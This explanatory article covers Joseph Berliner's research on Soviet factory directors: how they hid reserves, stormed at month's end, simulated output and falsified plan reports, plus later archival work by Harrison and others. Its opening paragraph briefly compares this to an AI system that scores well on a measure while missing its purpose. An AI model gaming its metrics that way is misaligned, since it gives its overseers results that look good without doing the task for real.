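# Joseph Berliner's Factory and Manager in the USSR and the gaming of Soviet plan targets

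## The Soviet factory and how Berliner studied it

Joseph Berliner (1921–2001) was an American economist who specialised in the Soviet Union. His book *Factory and Manager in the USSR*, published by Harvard University Press in 1957, describes how Soviet factory directors met the state's production targets, and how they bent or faked the results when they could not. *Erik Visits an American Grave, Part 2,171* (Erik, 2026), a short biography, recounts that Berliner could not go to the USSR for research, so he interviewed refugees in West Germany instead. Soviet factories have since become a common comparison in writing about artificial intelligence, because an AI system can also score well on a measure while missing its purpose. How useful the comparison is depends partly on what Soviet directors faced and partly on how good Berliner's evidence was.

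### From the Politburo to the factory

The Soviet state owned the factories and told each one what to produce. A *plan target* was the output or other result that an enterprise was legally required to achieve in a month, quarter or year. According to *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a study of accounting fraud by Soviet managers, industrial targets were usually set in rubles, with goods valued at fixed plan prices.

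Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, used government files from the 1930s to reconstruct how targets reached factories. In the summer before the plan year, the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee) and the government set a few broad "control figures", such as the gross output of heavy industry or the tonnage of rail freight. Gosplan, the State Planning Commission, then worked out a longer list of figures for each ministry. The ministry divided its figures among its main administrations. Each administration (*glavk*) ran one branch of industry, such as metals or wool, and divided its share among its factories. Officials at every level haggled with the level above through November and December, and the government approved the national plan around the new year. A quicker version of this cycle ran every quarter, and factories actually worked to the quarterly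 targets.

The director's immediate superior was the glavk, whose head or deputy head approved each factory's main targets. Inside the plant, the Soviet rule of "unified personal leadership", which Harrison describes citing Berliner's book, gave the director undivided responsibility, with deputies and section heads underneath. Local party officials also supervised the director, and they needed good figures from the factories in their area for their own careers.

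The process rarely ran on time. Most enterprises under the metals glavk got final approval of their 1937 annual plans in August or September of that year. The big steelworks at Kuznetsk received its target for metal spikes three weeks into the quarter it covered. Factories coped by working to provisional agreements with the glavk, which their superiors could always revise. Markevich and Gregory found that the Politburo, the government, Gosplan, the ministry and the glavk all made changes. In the middle of the second quarter of 1937, the metals glavk raised one factory's target for marketed output by 30 percent. A tin-plate works protested that year against two increases in a single quarter.

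Plans changed for several reasons. Stalin regarded the changes as a virtue, and wrote that a five-year plan was "only a plan approved as a first approximation". Some changes were responses to political emergencies. In early 1933 the Politburo tripled one region's allocation of vehicles so that officials there could collect grain, which wrecked a distribution plan already in force. More routinely, a glavk had its own total to reach, so it moved work from plants that had fallen behind to other plants. Directors tried to get their own plants' work reduced by claiming that equipment had broken, and some of these claims were no doubt true. When one factory asked to cut output while it repaired a furnace, the metals glavk refused and told it to postpone the repair. A director who had to postpone repairs was working to what economists call a *taut* plan, one with targets so close to capacity that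 any disruption leads to failure.

The factory's plan covered costs, productivity and finance as well as output. In practice, at least in the 1930s, output and product mix came first, and enterprises often filled in the other figures afterwards to complete their reports. The government knew this was a problem, and in 1937 it instructed officials to judge factories on finished goods of the proper quality and assortment rather than on gross production. Officials had evidently been using gross production as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the result that is really wanted.

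### The bonus threshold

The target mattered so much to directors personally because managers received a *bonus* (*premia*) for reaching it. According to figures Harrison takes from Berliner's book, a director whose monthly output fell short by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent.

Written out, the rule is a step. Let *S* be the director's basic salary, *b* the bonus as a fraction of it, *T* the monthly target and *q* the month's output:

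- if *q* < *T*, pay = *S*
- if *q* ≥ *T*, pay = *S*(1 + *b*), with *b* usually between 0.2 and 0.5

Under this rule, going from 90 to 99 percent of the target earned the director nothing, while reaching 100 percent earned the whole bonus. The value of an extra ton of steel to the director therefore depended almost entirely on where the month's total stood relative to the target, which was unrelated to how badly anyone needed the steel.

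Timing mattered for the same reason. A factory might have a target of 100 units a month and a bonus of 30 percent of the director's monthly salary, with no extra reward for beating the target. If it makes 100 units in each of three months, the director collects three bonuses, worth 90 percent of a month's salary. If it makes 110, then 95, then 95, the country gets the same 300 units but the director collects only one bonus. The director therefore has a reason to hold back ten units from the first month and report five in each of the next two. This incentive helps explain the hidden reserves that Berliner called the safety factor and the end-of-month rush called storming.

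Berliner's 1952 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, "The Informal Organization of the Soviet Firm", on which the book built, set out three goals that managers pursued: bonuses, profits and a quiet life. Profit was probably the weakest guide to daily decisions. Planners fixed the prices, and the steel plants in Markevich and Gregory's files were still waiting for approved financial plans when the quarter was mostly over. The wish for a quiet life gave managers a reason to meet the target, because missing it brought unwelcome attention from above, and missing it repeatedly could bring reprimands, a transfer or lasting damage to a career. Harrison lists managers' goals a little differently, as income, promotion and autonomy, and argues that most of them came down to fulfilling the plan. The rest of the management team shared in the bonus too, so a director who missed the target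 let down the people whose help and silence he depended on.

### Refugees and newspapers

Berliner got his interviews through the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System, which Harvard's Russian Research Center carried out for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted to know about Soviet defence capabilities, but the sociologist Alex Inkeles and the social psychologist Raymond Bauer, who designed the study, had wider interests and kept expanding it. It eventually cost more than $900,000. Brandenberger (2020), in *A Guide to Working with the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social*, reports that between September 1950 and May 1951 the team collected nearly ten thousand written questionnaires from Soviet refugees in West Germany and Austria and invited 279 of the refugees to interviews. Further interviewing in New York brought the total to 331 people and 707 interviews. About half of the interviews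 were life histories, and the rest covered special topics, including the economy.

The interviewees were mostly people displaced to the West by the war: former prisoners of war, forced labourers, collaborators with the German occupation and refugees who had avoided being sent home. Those who could describe factories included engineers, bookkeepers, at least one plant manager and the chief engineer of a rubber plant. Berliner and a colleague, Alex Peskin, led a group discussion with the chief engineer and three other respondents, one of them also an engineer.

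To protect relatives still in the USSR, the project promised the refugees anonymity and forbade recording their voices, so no sound recording of any interview exists. Interviewers took notes, paused from time to time to dictate an English version into a machine, and sent the dictation to German typists who knew no Russian. A quotation from one of these transcripts is therefore an interviewer's summary in translation. It is good enough evidence that a practice existed, but much less reliable for the exact words a manager used for it.

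Berliner's second source was the Soviet press. Censors controlled everything in it, but it still exposed managers' misdeeds, as Berliner explained in his 2001 essay *The Contribution of the Soviet Archives*. Lenin had feared that managers and workers with secure jobs and no profit motive would take things easy. His answer was *samokritika*, or "self-criticism", a permanent campaign in which newspapers exposed slack and selfish behaviour. An engineer might write in to complain that his director was skipping stages of production to raise the output figure at the expense of quality. A planning official might report that factories were sending agents to their suppliers with gifts and bribes. Readers needed some training to use this material, because an editor could plant an article to serve the Party's purposes or his own.

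The main argument for using both refugee interviews and the Soviet press is that they are biased in different ways. A refugee might exaggerate the system's faults out of bitterness, while a Soviet editor had good reason to protect the system and blame individuals. When both describe the same trick, neither motive alone can explain the agreement. However, aggrieved refugees and campaigning newspapers both focused on what went wrong, so their agreement is strong evidence that Soviet managers did these things but weak evidence of how often.

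David Granick, the other leading Western student of Soviet management, did not use refugee testimony for his 1954 book on the Soviet industrial firm. He relied entirely on Soviet documents, as Michael Kaser points out in a review of Berliner's *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry*. Critics therefore couldn't accuse him of relying on embittered witnesses, but he could use only what censors had let through. The two men later swapped methods, with Berliner writing his 1976 book on innovation from published material and Granick interviewing managers and ministers in Eastern Europe.

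### Can the refugees be trusted?

The interviewees had fled the Soviet Union or refused to go back, so they may have been poor witnesses to it, and the project's own figures give some reason for concern. About 80 percent had been arrested or had relatives who had. About 95 percent were Slavs, compared with 76 percent of the Soviet population. Only 19 of the 331 admitted to having been Communist Party members or candidates for membership. This is a particular problem for a study of management because Soviet managers were generally party members, so either few of the interviewees had ever run a factory or some were hiding their past. Most had also left during the war, so their working knowledge was largely of the 1930s.

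Some of this bias matters less than it first appears. The team looked for informants from particular groups rather than a cross-section of the population, and an unrepresentative bookkeeper can still explain accurately how a bonus worked. By Brandenberger's account, many interviewees held socialist views on economic and social questions, and only a small minority were hostile to everything Soviet. The bias would most distort estimates of how common or serious a practice was.

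In the mid-1950s the Hungarian economist János Kornai interviewed managers in his own country's light industry for the book published in English as *Overcentralization in Economic Administration*. These managers were still in their jobs, inside a communist state, and were talking to a fellow citizen. Kornai too found managers preoccupied with reaching 100 percent of the plan, rushing at the end of the period, and wary of doing so well that the planners would ask for more next time. His findings can't confirm any particular claim about Soviet factories. But Hungary had copied the Soviet planning system, so they make it hard to dismiss Soviet refugees' accounts of the same habits as the product of grudges.

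The complaint that the testimony was out of date became much weaker in the 1980s, when a new wave of emigrants reached the West. The Soviet Interview Project surveyed 2,793 people who had arrived in the United States between 1979 and 1982, and asked about their last "normal" period of life before they decided to leave. In smaller studies from the same decade, Stephen Shenfield and Philip Hanson, and separately Susan Linz, questioned people who had worked in Soviet economic administration. These people described conditions that Berliner's informants would have recognized, in which small deceptions were routine and large ones dangerous. Harrison notes, however, that the Soviet authorities let only low-level staff emigrate, and that these people often knew of important events at second hand.

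Berliner lived to see the first results from the opened Soviet archives, and judged that Western research "had got it largely right". He wrote that the Soviet Union in the files was "perfectly recognizable" to people who had studied it from outside. He thought the archives added most about the top leadership and least about enterprises, where inspectors' reports mainly confirmed the illicit behaviour that scholars already knew of. He was not a neutral judge, since that Western research included his own best-known book. Markevich and Gregory, who worked directly in the files, also concluded that they supported the general Western picture: late plans, chaotic planning, an emphasis on output above all, and enterprises that "gamed" their superiors. Gregory also had a stake in the older literature, having interviewed emigrants himself, though Markevich came from the Russian Academy of Sciences.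 Their files date from the 1930s, the decade that most of Berliner's refugees remembered, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared for at least that period.

That supports Berliner's account of what managers did, but the interviews could not establish how much of it they did because, as Harrison remarks of this literature, informants mostly supplied impressions instead of data.

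## The safety factor and month-end storming

Soviet directors could not rely on their supplies arriving or their targets staying the same, and they lost their bonus if they missed a monthly target by one percent. They protected themselves by keeping a reserve, which Berliner called the *safety factor*. They understated their plants' capacity to the planners, ordered more materials than they needed, hid stocks and spare workers, and stopped a little above the target even when they could have produced more.

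Harrison describes hidden reserves as self-insurance. If a delivery failed, a director could use the hidden stock or trade it for whatever was missing. Directors had to hide the reserve because it was illegal and because planners who learned of it would have ordered the factory to use it. In cases that Harrison studied, party investigators found that a textile factory near Vladimir had met its 1952 plan with more equipment than the plan allowed, and that a building-materials factory near Moscow had hired too many workers. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan grew part of its crop on land it had not declared, which inflated its reported yields.

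Investigators seldom found such reserves, and when they did, it was because an insider had reported the manager for other abuses, such as corruption or nepotism. Harrison suggests that few cases reached the files because self-insurance generally worked. That is plausible, but the files would also contain few cases if the practice were rare, so the belief that hidden reserves were common rests mostly on interviews and the press. Walder (1989), in *Factory and Manager in an Era of Reform*, lists hoarding of capacity, labour and inventories among Berliner's main findings and judges that the pattern survived into the 1980s, slightly altered.

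Hoarding cost factories little. Cliff's *The crisis in industry*, a chapter of a Marxist critique of the Soviet economy, quotes Berliner's observation that factories paid no interest on idle materials and equipment. The Soviet economist A. Arakelian complained that an enterprise gained only some floor space by selling surplus machinery.

The planning calendar also encouraged directors to over-order. Factories had to request supplies for the coming year in July and August, but they didn't receive their production plans until November or later, so they were partly guessing. Supply officials knew little about what each factory needed and often cut every request by the same percentage. If the usual cut is 20 percent, a factory that needs 100 tons of steel has to ask for 125. Cliff describes how the cuts led factories to exaggerate more the next time. Production plans also kept changing after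 the supply plans were settled. *Izvestia* reported that one oil-equipment plant in Baku had its production plan changed 15 times in 1954.

Some directors tried to do without suppliers by making their own parts, down to the bolts and screws. All of this was sensible for a single factory, but it tied up materials that other factories were short of, which gave their directors more reason to hoard.

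### Blat and supply agents

Hoarded steel did not help a factory that had run out of bricks, so a director also needed *blat*, the use of personal connections to obtain supplies or favours, and often a *tolkach* (literally a "pusher"), an agent who visited other plants to get materials. Walder, summarising Berliner, describes procurement as an overriding concern of Soviet managers, who relied heavily on these agents and their contacts.

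Gosplan's journal reported one of the deals that resulted. A heavy machinery factory wanted 2.5 million bricks from a building organisation and offered the official price plus 800 tons of coal, 250 tons of timber, 11 tons of kerosene and various smaller items. Such barter was illegal, but according to Cliff it was very widespread. Because coal and timber could be traded this way, a director might hoard them even if the factory had no use for them.

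Connections were themselves a form of insurance, because a supplier who owed a director a favour might deliver to that factory first when there wasn't enough for everyone. Harrison records a Russian joke that *ZiS*, a make of luxury car, also stood for *znakomstvo i sviazi*, "acquaintance and contacts". However, a tolkach sent materials to the factory with the best contacts, which was not necessarily where the state most needed them.

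### The ratchet

Directors also held back because a good result could raise their next target. Planners usually started from what a factory had already achieved and asked for at least that much the next time, a practice called the *ratchet*. In 1954 the Kornevskii brick plant cut its baking time to 9.8 hours, when the industry average was 12.4, and planners set its 1955 target at 9.7 hours. The plant had trouble getting raw materials, missed its plan for the first quarter and was listed as a lagging enterprise, even though it was still getting more out of its equipment than other brick plants that had fulfilled their plans.

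Directors who had seen this happen kept quiet about what their plants could do. The head of one firm's planning section saw no reason to "go in for charity" by telling the authorities about spare capacity. One of Berliner's informants said that the factory's party secretary even helped the director bargain for a low plan, and started pressing him to fulfil it only once it was settled.

An invented example shows when a director gains by holding back output. Suppose the director gets a bonus of 30 for reaching the target and 2 more for every point above it. The first year's target is 100, and the second year's target will equal the first year's output. The factory can make 110 in the first year. In the second year it may be able to make 110 again, or only 104.

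| First-year output | First-year bonus | Second-year bonus if capacity stays at 110 | Second-year bonus if capacity falls to 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 50 | 30 (total 80) | 0 (total 50) |
| 103 | 36 | 44 (total 80) | 32 (total 68) |

If capacity stays at 110, the director earns 80 over the two years whether first-year output is 110 or 103. Each extra point of output in the first year earns 2, but it also raises the second year's target by one point, which takes 2 away. If capacity falls to 104 in the second year, a director who made 110 in the first misses the new target and loses that year's whole bonus, while a director who made 103 beats the new target by a point. If *p* is the chance of a bad second year, producing 110 is worth 80 − 30*p* on average and producing 103 is worth 80 − 12*p*. Any risk of a bad year therefore favours restraint, as long as the director cares about the second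 year's bonus as much as the first's.

Many directors had reason to care less about future targets. Cliff quotes studies from 1934 and 1936 in which between 25 and 35 percent of directors had held their posts for less than a year. Suppose that the director in the example has a 30 percent chance of leaving before the second bonus is paid. Producing 103 is then better than producing 110 only if the chance of a bad year is greater than one in three. A director who expects to leave soon may do best to produce as much as possible now and let a successor deal with the higher target.

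*The Ratchet* (Keren, Miller and Thornton, 1983) calculates the output that would maximise the present value of a manager's bonuses under the usual Soviet scheme. It finds that the ratchet typically, but not always, holds output below capacity. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues, 1987) reaches a similar conclusion for a bonus of the same form as the one in the example. It also shows that planners could use a ratchet to get managers to reveal how fast average capacity was growing. Soviet managers therefore did not always hide capacity, but supplies were so unreliable, and targets changed so often, that most directors had good reason to fear a bad year.

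In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), the MIT economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that when a target is out of reach, the ratchet may instead tempt an enterprise to miss it badly. If the first target in the example were 115, the director would get no bonus in the first year whatever the factory did. If capacity held, producing 110 would lead to a target of 110 and a bonus of 30 the next year, while producing only 90 would lead to a target of 90 and a bonus of 70.

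It is hard to measure how much output the Soviet Union lost this way because nobody recorded the goods that factories chose not to make. Such effects are hard to measure even in modern companies. *The Ratchet Effect* (2022), which used nine annual surveys covering 2011 to 2019, showed that the tests in earlier studies could find a ratchet effect where there was none. The evidence on Soviet directors is mostly testimony, press reports like the one about the brick plant, and models.

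### Paying for an honest forecast

The Soviet authorities knew that managers understated their capacity, and in 1971 they began to introduce a bonus scheme meant to stop it. Weitzman, who worked out the scheme's mathematics, argued that planners could not simply drop targets and pay for output, because other factories had to know in advance what they would receive. A shortage of an intermediate good could stop production further along, while an unexpected surplus was nearly worthless. The new scheme therefore paid managers for honest forecasts.

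It worked in three stages. The planners first gave the enterprise a tentative target, *T*₀, and a tentative bonus fund, *B*₀. The enterprise then chose its own target, *T*, which could be higher or lower. Finally it produced an amount *q* and received a bonus fund that depended on all of these:

- if *q* ≥ *T*, bonus = *B*₀ + β(*T* − *T*₀) + α(*q* − *T*)
- if *q* < *T*, bonus = *B*₀ + β(*T* − *T*₀) − γ(*T* − *q*)

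The enterprise earns β for each unit it promises above the tentative target and α for each unit it delivers beyond its promise. It loses γ for each unit it promises but fails to deliver. The scheme works only if 0 < α < β < γ. Soviet guidelines required α to be at least 30 percent below β, and γ at least 30 percent above it.

Within a single period, a factory earns the most by promising exactly what it can make. Suppose that *T*₀ is 100, *B*₀ is 30, and α, β and γ are 1, 2 and 3. A factory that can make exactly 110 earns 50 if it promises 110. If it promises 100 and makes 110, it earns 40, because the planners pay less for the ten units it did not promise. If it promises 120, it also earns 40, because the penalty for the ten missing units is larger than the reward for promising them.

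If a factory isn't sure how much it can make, raising its target by a unit gains it β − α if it delivers that unit and loses it γ − β if it doesn't. Hildebrandt (1976), in *The U.S. Versus the Soviet Incentive Models*, showed that this is the same problem as a shopkeeper deciding how much stock to hold, who can lose money on both unsold goods and empty shelves. The factory's best target is the one it has a probability of (γ − β)/(γ − α) of reaching. With coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, that probability is one half, so the factory promises its median estimate. If the planners raise γ to 5, the probability becomes three quarters and the factory promises less.

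A ratchet takes away the reward for honesty. If the planners set next year's tentative target equal to this year's output and leave *B*₀ at 30, a director who promises and makes 110 in both years earns 50 and then 30. A director who promises and makes only 100 in the first year, and 110 in the second, earns 30 and then 50. Both earn 80 in total, but the second produces ten fewer units.

Weitzman recognised this problem but left it out of his formal analysis because it was "very messy". He thought the reform made it much less acute, since planners were supposed to fix the targets and coefficients for five years at a time. An honest factory in the example would then collect its extra 20 every year until the next five-year plan. But he could not tell whether planners were keeping to this, and noted that they had sometimes adjusted past bonus schemes to even out payments between enterprises.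 Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, also observed that planners typically revise an incentive scheme as a firm's results reveal what it can do. A manager who expects this has reason to be careful about what those results reveal. Grigoriadis, in university lecture slides, states that the Soviet scheme failed in practice because of the ratchet. That fits the theory, although Weitzman, writing while enterprises were still changing over, found the scheme's actual effect hard to judge.

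### Storming

*Storming* (*shturmovshchina*) was the rush of production at the end of a month, quarter or year. Filtzer (1996), in *Labor discipline and the decline of the soviet system*, describes the pace of work in Soviet factories as highly irregular. Workers had periods of intense labour, usually with forced overtime, and a great deal of slow work and wasted time in between.

The bonus threshold explains why directors were willing to rush. On the 25th of the month, a director whose factory had finished 80 percent of its target would lose the whole bonus by carrying on at the normal pace, so it was worth paying for overtime, putting off maintenance and letting quality slip to meet the target. But the threshold doesn't explain why the factory was behind on the 25th, since steady work would have earned the same bonus.

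Late supplies explain much of the month-end rush. A plant whose steel arrived on the 18th had twelve days to do a month's work. Each rush also made another more likely, because the factory began the new month with tired workers, overdue repairs and empty stores, and was behind again by the time it recovered. Filtzer adds poor labour discipline, a cause that has little to do with managers' bonuses. He treats it as part of an antagonistic relationship between the Soviet elite and the workforce. The two explanations are compatible, since a director's bonus can account for the overtime at the end of the month, while workers had their own reasons for taking it easy at the beginning.

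A month-end rush could not always make up a shortfall. At the end of September 1943, a tank factory in the Urals city of Chelyabinsk still had 44 percent of its monthly plan to complete. The provincial party secretary told the director to finish it in five days, but the factory took about fifteen. Factories that could not catch up sometimes counted output from the next month in their reports for the current one.

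One of the worst cases in Harrison's files also came from Chelyabinsk, this time in housing. In 1957 Khrushchev's government promised to end the urban housing shortage within 10 to 12 years, and local officials were under pressure to show quick results. In 1960 the city's builders completed more than half of the year's plan in December, compared with about 8 percent at an even pace. They had done the same in 1958 and 1959.

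In the last days of 1960, the city's party and government leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished, with 50,000 square metres of space. The blocks lacked floors, plastering, water, drainage and heating, and some had no roofs. A new boarding school and four of six new kindergartens closed or never opened. Repairs cost 16 million rubles for the housing added in 1958 and 11 million for the housing added in 1959. The city administration had also been collecting large illegal bonuses. In 1959 its executive cut its own construction plan, failed to complete even the reduced plan properly, and shared out a million rubles for fulfilling it.

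The affair became public because the residents were furious, and even then the provincial party defended the officials responsible. Party investigators probably pursued it because it was so serious, which makes it poor evidence of an ordinary December. But it does show how far a rush could go when the officials who certified the work also gained from it.

### The comparison with China

If bonuses and taut plans caused storming, it should have been less common where both were weaker. Walder's research on China offers a rough test. Between 1984 and 1986 he did 56 interviews in state enterprises, government offices and banks in seven Chinese cities, and he spoke at greater length with eight emigrants in Hong Kong. He reports that Chinese factory directors did not receive large bonuses for meeting quotas, and that their plans were less taut than Soviet ones. Storming was also much less common,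 especially by the 1970s.

This is what the incentive explanation predicts, and it counts against the idea that any state-owned factory will rush at the end of the month. It doesn't prove that the bonuses were responsible. Looser plans alone would have reduced storming, because fewer factories would have been behind near the deadline. After the mid-1960s, Chinese factories also got less of their material through the plan and built steadier relationships with other suppliers, so they may have had fewer late deliveries to make up for.

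The Hungarian managers Kornai studied also stormed, which fits the same pattern. But they worked under a copy of the whole Soviet system, so we cannot use their experience to separate the effect of bonuses from that of taut plans either.

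## Simulation and falsified reports

Storming and hidden reserves did not always get a factory to its target. A director who was still going to fall short could make goods that counted towards the target but did not serve its purpose. Berliner called this *simulation*. The director could also report goods that did not exist.

In simulation, the reported figure is true, but someone has distorted the product mix, quality or definition behind it. One example is skipping stages of production, a typical press complaint that Berliner described. Suppose a machine normally takes ten hours of work, and the director cuts two hours of finishing and testing. The same workforce can then make 25 percent more machines. An inspector who counts them will get the reported number, and will discover the problem only by examining the machines or talking to the customer. Designing goods to suit the unit of measurement,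 as in the well-known story about nails, is also simulation.

Officials could also inflate reported output by changing definitions. Berliner tells of a researcher who noticed that in one year Soviet spending on housing construction fell while the reported quantity of new housing rose. The report gave "total floor space", where earlier reports had given "dwelling floor space". According to a technical encyclopedia, total floor space includes hallways and stairwells, which makes it about 30 percent larger. If builders finished 100,000 square metres of dwelling space one year and 90,000 the next, the switch would turn a 10 percent fall into an apparent 17 percent rise.

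This happened in published state statistics rather than a factory's report, so the practice was not limited to directors chasing bonuses. But the new figure was accurate for what it measured, and the researcher could recover a consistent series by adjusting for the 30 percent, which is impossible with an invented number.

### Adding goods on paper

*Pripiski* (literally "add-ons") were fictitious output added to a report of plan fulfilment. Because the plan had the force of law, adding them was a crime, called "deception of the state". The supplier also usually needed the buyer to keep quiet, because the buyer had its own target to meet and would notice that the goods had not arrived.

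Simulation and lying were not always easy to tell apart. In 1952 a furniture factory valued its output at provisional prices, which were higher than the ones officials later confirmed, so its report overstated the value of furniture it had actually made. In 1953 the commandant of a prison-labour brickworks near Moscow counted more than a third of a million bricks that nobody had graded for quality. Harrison found both cases in party files and classes them as fraud.

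Berliner's informants thought that managers rarely invented figures outright. In the passages Harrison quotes from the 1957 book, they call making up a figure "a great crime", but report that managers often chose to "prolong the day", or the month, by counting output from the start of the next period towards the current one. A former ministry official among the later emigrants told Shenfield and Hanson that falsification was very dangerous because "everyone is checking up all the time". Nearly everyone Linz questioned knew about falsified reports except the accountants, although they had presumably prepared some of them.

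Factory no. 255, the Chelyabinsk tank factory that was so far behind in September 1943, had got into trouble by prolonging August, which meant counting tanks made in September toward the August plan. On 31 August it reported to Moscow that it had completed the month's plan, but it did not finish until 15 September, which left only half the month for September's tanks. On 2 October it reported fulfilling 100.3 percent of the September plan, which it did not complete until 15 October. It then had to report no output for the first two weeks of October, because it had already counted the tanks it made in those weeks.

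The factory was about two weeks behind at the end of August and no further behind at the end of September, and it did eventually build each tank it had borrowed from the next month. The scheme probably failed because it looked too successful. On 6 October the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they had not earned it and began to grumble.

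### Harrison's court and party files

Informants could say that large frauds were rare, but they had no figures. Harrison looked for figures in two sets of Soviet records. One set came from the crackdown that followed a secret government decree against pripiski, issued in July 1946. There were 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947, and justice officials sent Moscow short summaries of 59 of them. Courts typically sent the offenders to prison, and sentenced four people to death.

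The other set came from the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Managers generally belonged to the party, and a member could not appear in court until the party had expelled him. Between 1943 and 1962 the commission's investigators looked into 101 complaints of plan fraud and considered 88 proven.

The frauds in these records were mostly large. The average shortfall they hid was 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party investigations. Most of the records lacked this figure, so the averages cover only 10 trials and 29 investigations. The medians were lower, at about 22 and 16 percent. The plans also covered different lengths of time, and faking a quarter of one month's output is a much smaller fraud than faking a quarter of a year's. Even so, the party cases lasted between seven and eight months on average, and the median loss in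 them was 329,000 rubles, when an average monthly wage was somewhere between 570 and 1,000 rubles.

Managers who lied seldom claimed to have beaten the target by much. In the 16 party cases that give the reported result, the lowest was 100 percent of the target and the median 100.9. The bonus threshold and the ratchet would both lead to this. Under the ratchet, a bigger lie could have raised the next target, which the factory would then have had to meet with real goods or another lie.

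### Four classes of fraud

Harrison sorts the party cases by how the manager covered the shortfall. He has also published the coded data in *Soviet Plan Fraud*, so other researchers can check the sorting.

| Class | How the manager covered the shortfall | Cases | Average size as a share of a year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-insurance | Used hidden equipment, workers or land | 5 | 3 percent (1 case) |
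| Coinsurance | Counted goods that were not yet finished, while the buyer waited and kept quiet | 21 | 7 percent (12 cases) |
| Simple fraud | Reported missing or substandard goods, with no intention of making up the difference | 15 | 17 percent (4 cases) |
| Joint venture | Arranged with the buyer to record a sale without goods, or to count the same goods twice | 23 | 18 percent (9 cases) |

Another 31 cases were too vague to classify, and some cases belong in more than one class. Self-insurance counted as deception because a factory that hid some equipment or workers overstated its productivity. The tank factory is an example of coinsurance. Simple frauds included the unfinished Chelyabinsk apartment blocks and a transport depot that invented journeys for its drivers. A manager who committed simple fraud had to hope that the buyer would not notice, at least until the manager had moved to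 another job.

Joint ventures were almost entirely rural. A potato scheme in Zhitomir province, in Soviet Ukraine, shows how a buyer and a seller could both fulfil their plans without any goods. In 1960 the western provinces of Ukraine were supposed to send 607,000 tons of potatoes to the industrial east. On 1 November they were 147,000 tons short, and the Ukrainian government agreed to count certificates for potatoes that the farms would store over the winter and ship in the spring. On 12 November the leaders of Ovruch ward met the local farm managers and issued receipts for 2,000 tons. The scheme then worked as follows:

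1. The state procurement office paid the farms the official buying price of 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles.
2. In the spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver. Under the agreement they had to buy the missing potatoes back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton, so they paid the office 1.4 million rubles.
3. The farms kept receipts showing that they had met their plan. The office's books showed 2,000 tons bought and sold at the planned margin.

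The farms lost 360 rubles on every ton, or 720,000 rubles in all, and people in eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes. The two sets of accounts agreed, so an auditor who checked only the paperwork would have found nothing wrong. The signs of trouble were farms that could not pay their workers and townspeople who had money but little to buy. Party investigators found similar schemes for milk and butter across the province.

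In the other kind of joint venture, which Harrison calls a carousel, the goods were real but the state bought them twice. In December 1958, officials in Krasnyi Kholm, a ward of Kalinin province, were going to miss their target of 38.4 tons of dairy products. They told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send agents to buy dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The agents brought back 1.5 tons, which the farms sold to the state at a loss. The state then recorded butter it had already bought once as new output, and shoppers in those towns had less of it.

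### Were large frauds rare?

The informants believed that constant checking made large frauds too dangerous to be common. Harrison's cases show that checking was a weaker obstacle than they thought, since managers kept up large frauds for months, often with help from the officials who should have stopped them.

It is much harder to say how common such frauds were. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of enterprises, so the 88 proven cases in twenty years could mean that large frauds were rare or that investigators missed most of them. The cases on file were also unrepresentative. In the late 1950s the control commission took up about 1,000 of the more than 10,000 petitions it received each year on all subjects, and Russian justice officials summarised only about a quarter of their 121 trials. In both instances the officials probably chose the more serious cases, which would make the average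 fraud look larger than it was.

Harrison argues from research on scientific misconduct that small frauds must have been far more common than large ones. In a review of surveys, 2 percent of scientists admitted to fabricating data, while 34 percent admitted to lesser malpractice. If Soviet managers behaved at all similarly, the files must be missing nearly all of the small frauds. This agrees with what the emigrants said, but it depends on an assumption about how people cheat in general.

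The files also contain fewer medium-sized conspiracies, of about three to five people, than a standard statistical distribution would predict. Harrison suggests that groups of this size were the best at avoiding detection, because they were large enough for members to cover for one another and small enough to hold together. That may be right, but such groups may also have been less common.

### Equal cheating and the Riazan affair

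Western economists who wanted to measure Soviet growth needed to know whether managers falsified their reports more in some years than in others. In 1956 the economist Alec Nove proposed a "law of equal cheating," which held that managers had no reason to do so, and that false reports would therefore exaggerate the level of output but not its growth.

If true output is *Y* and managers add a fraction *c* to it, reported output is (1 + *c*)*Y*, which grows at the same rate as *Y* as long as *c* stays constant. Suppose true output rises from 100 to 106. If managers add 5 percent in both years, reported output rises from 105 to 111.3, which is still 6 percent growth. But if they add 2 percent in the first year and 5 percent in the second, reported output rises from 102 to 111.3, or about 9 percent.

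Nove's law was convenient, and for decades nobody had the records to test it. The economist Gregory Grossman complained that it occupied an "unmerited throne" and suspected that managers cheated more when their plans were more ambitious. Harrison's party cases do rise and fall over time, with peaks during the war, in 1952 and in 1960.

Harrison argues that waves of cases did not simply reflect closer investigation, which should have turned up more small offences and lowered the average size. Instead, the average loss was larger in years with more cases, by more than 10 percent for each additional case. The control commission also admitted in 1961 that it had neglected warnings about false reporting in agriculture. This is good evidence that crackdowns do not explain the waves, although the commission's files contain fewer than five cases a year on average, and its choice of cases could still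 have changed over time.

The 1960 peak coincided with the Riazan affair, the only time plan fraud became a national scandal. Khrushchev had promised that the Soviet Union would match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which required raising meat deliveries from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader of Riazan province, south-east of Moscow, made ambitious promises, Khrushchev endorsed them in public, and other provinces followed.

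Farms slaughtered their herds, including horses. Officials counted future deliveries as already made, and provinces bought meat from one another and delivered it again. A province could fill its quota with its neighbours' meat only until the neighbours tried to do the same. By October 1960 Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and owed 350 million. The scandal broke in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, and in May the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting.

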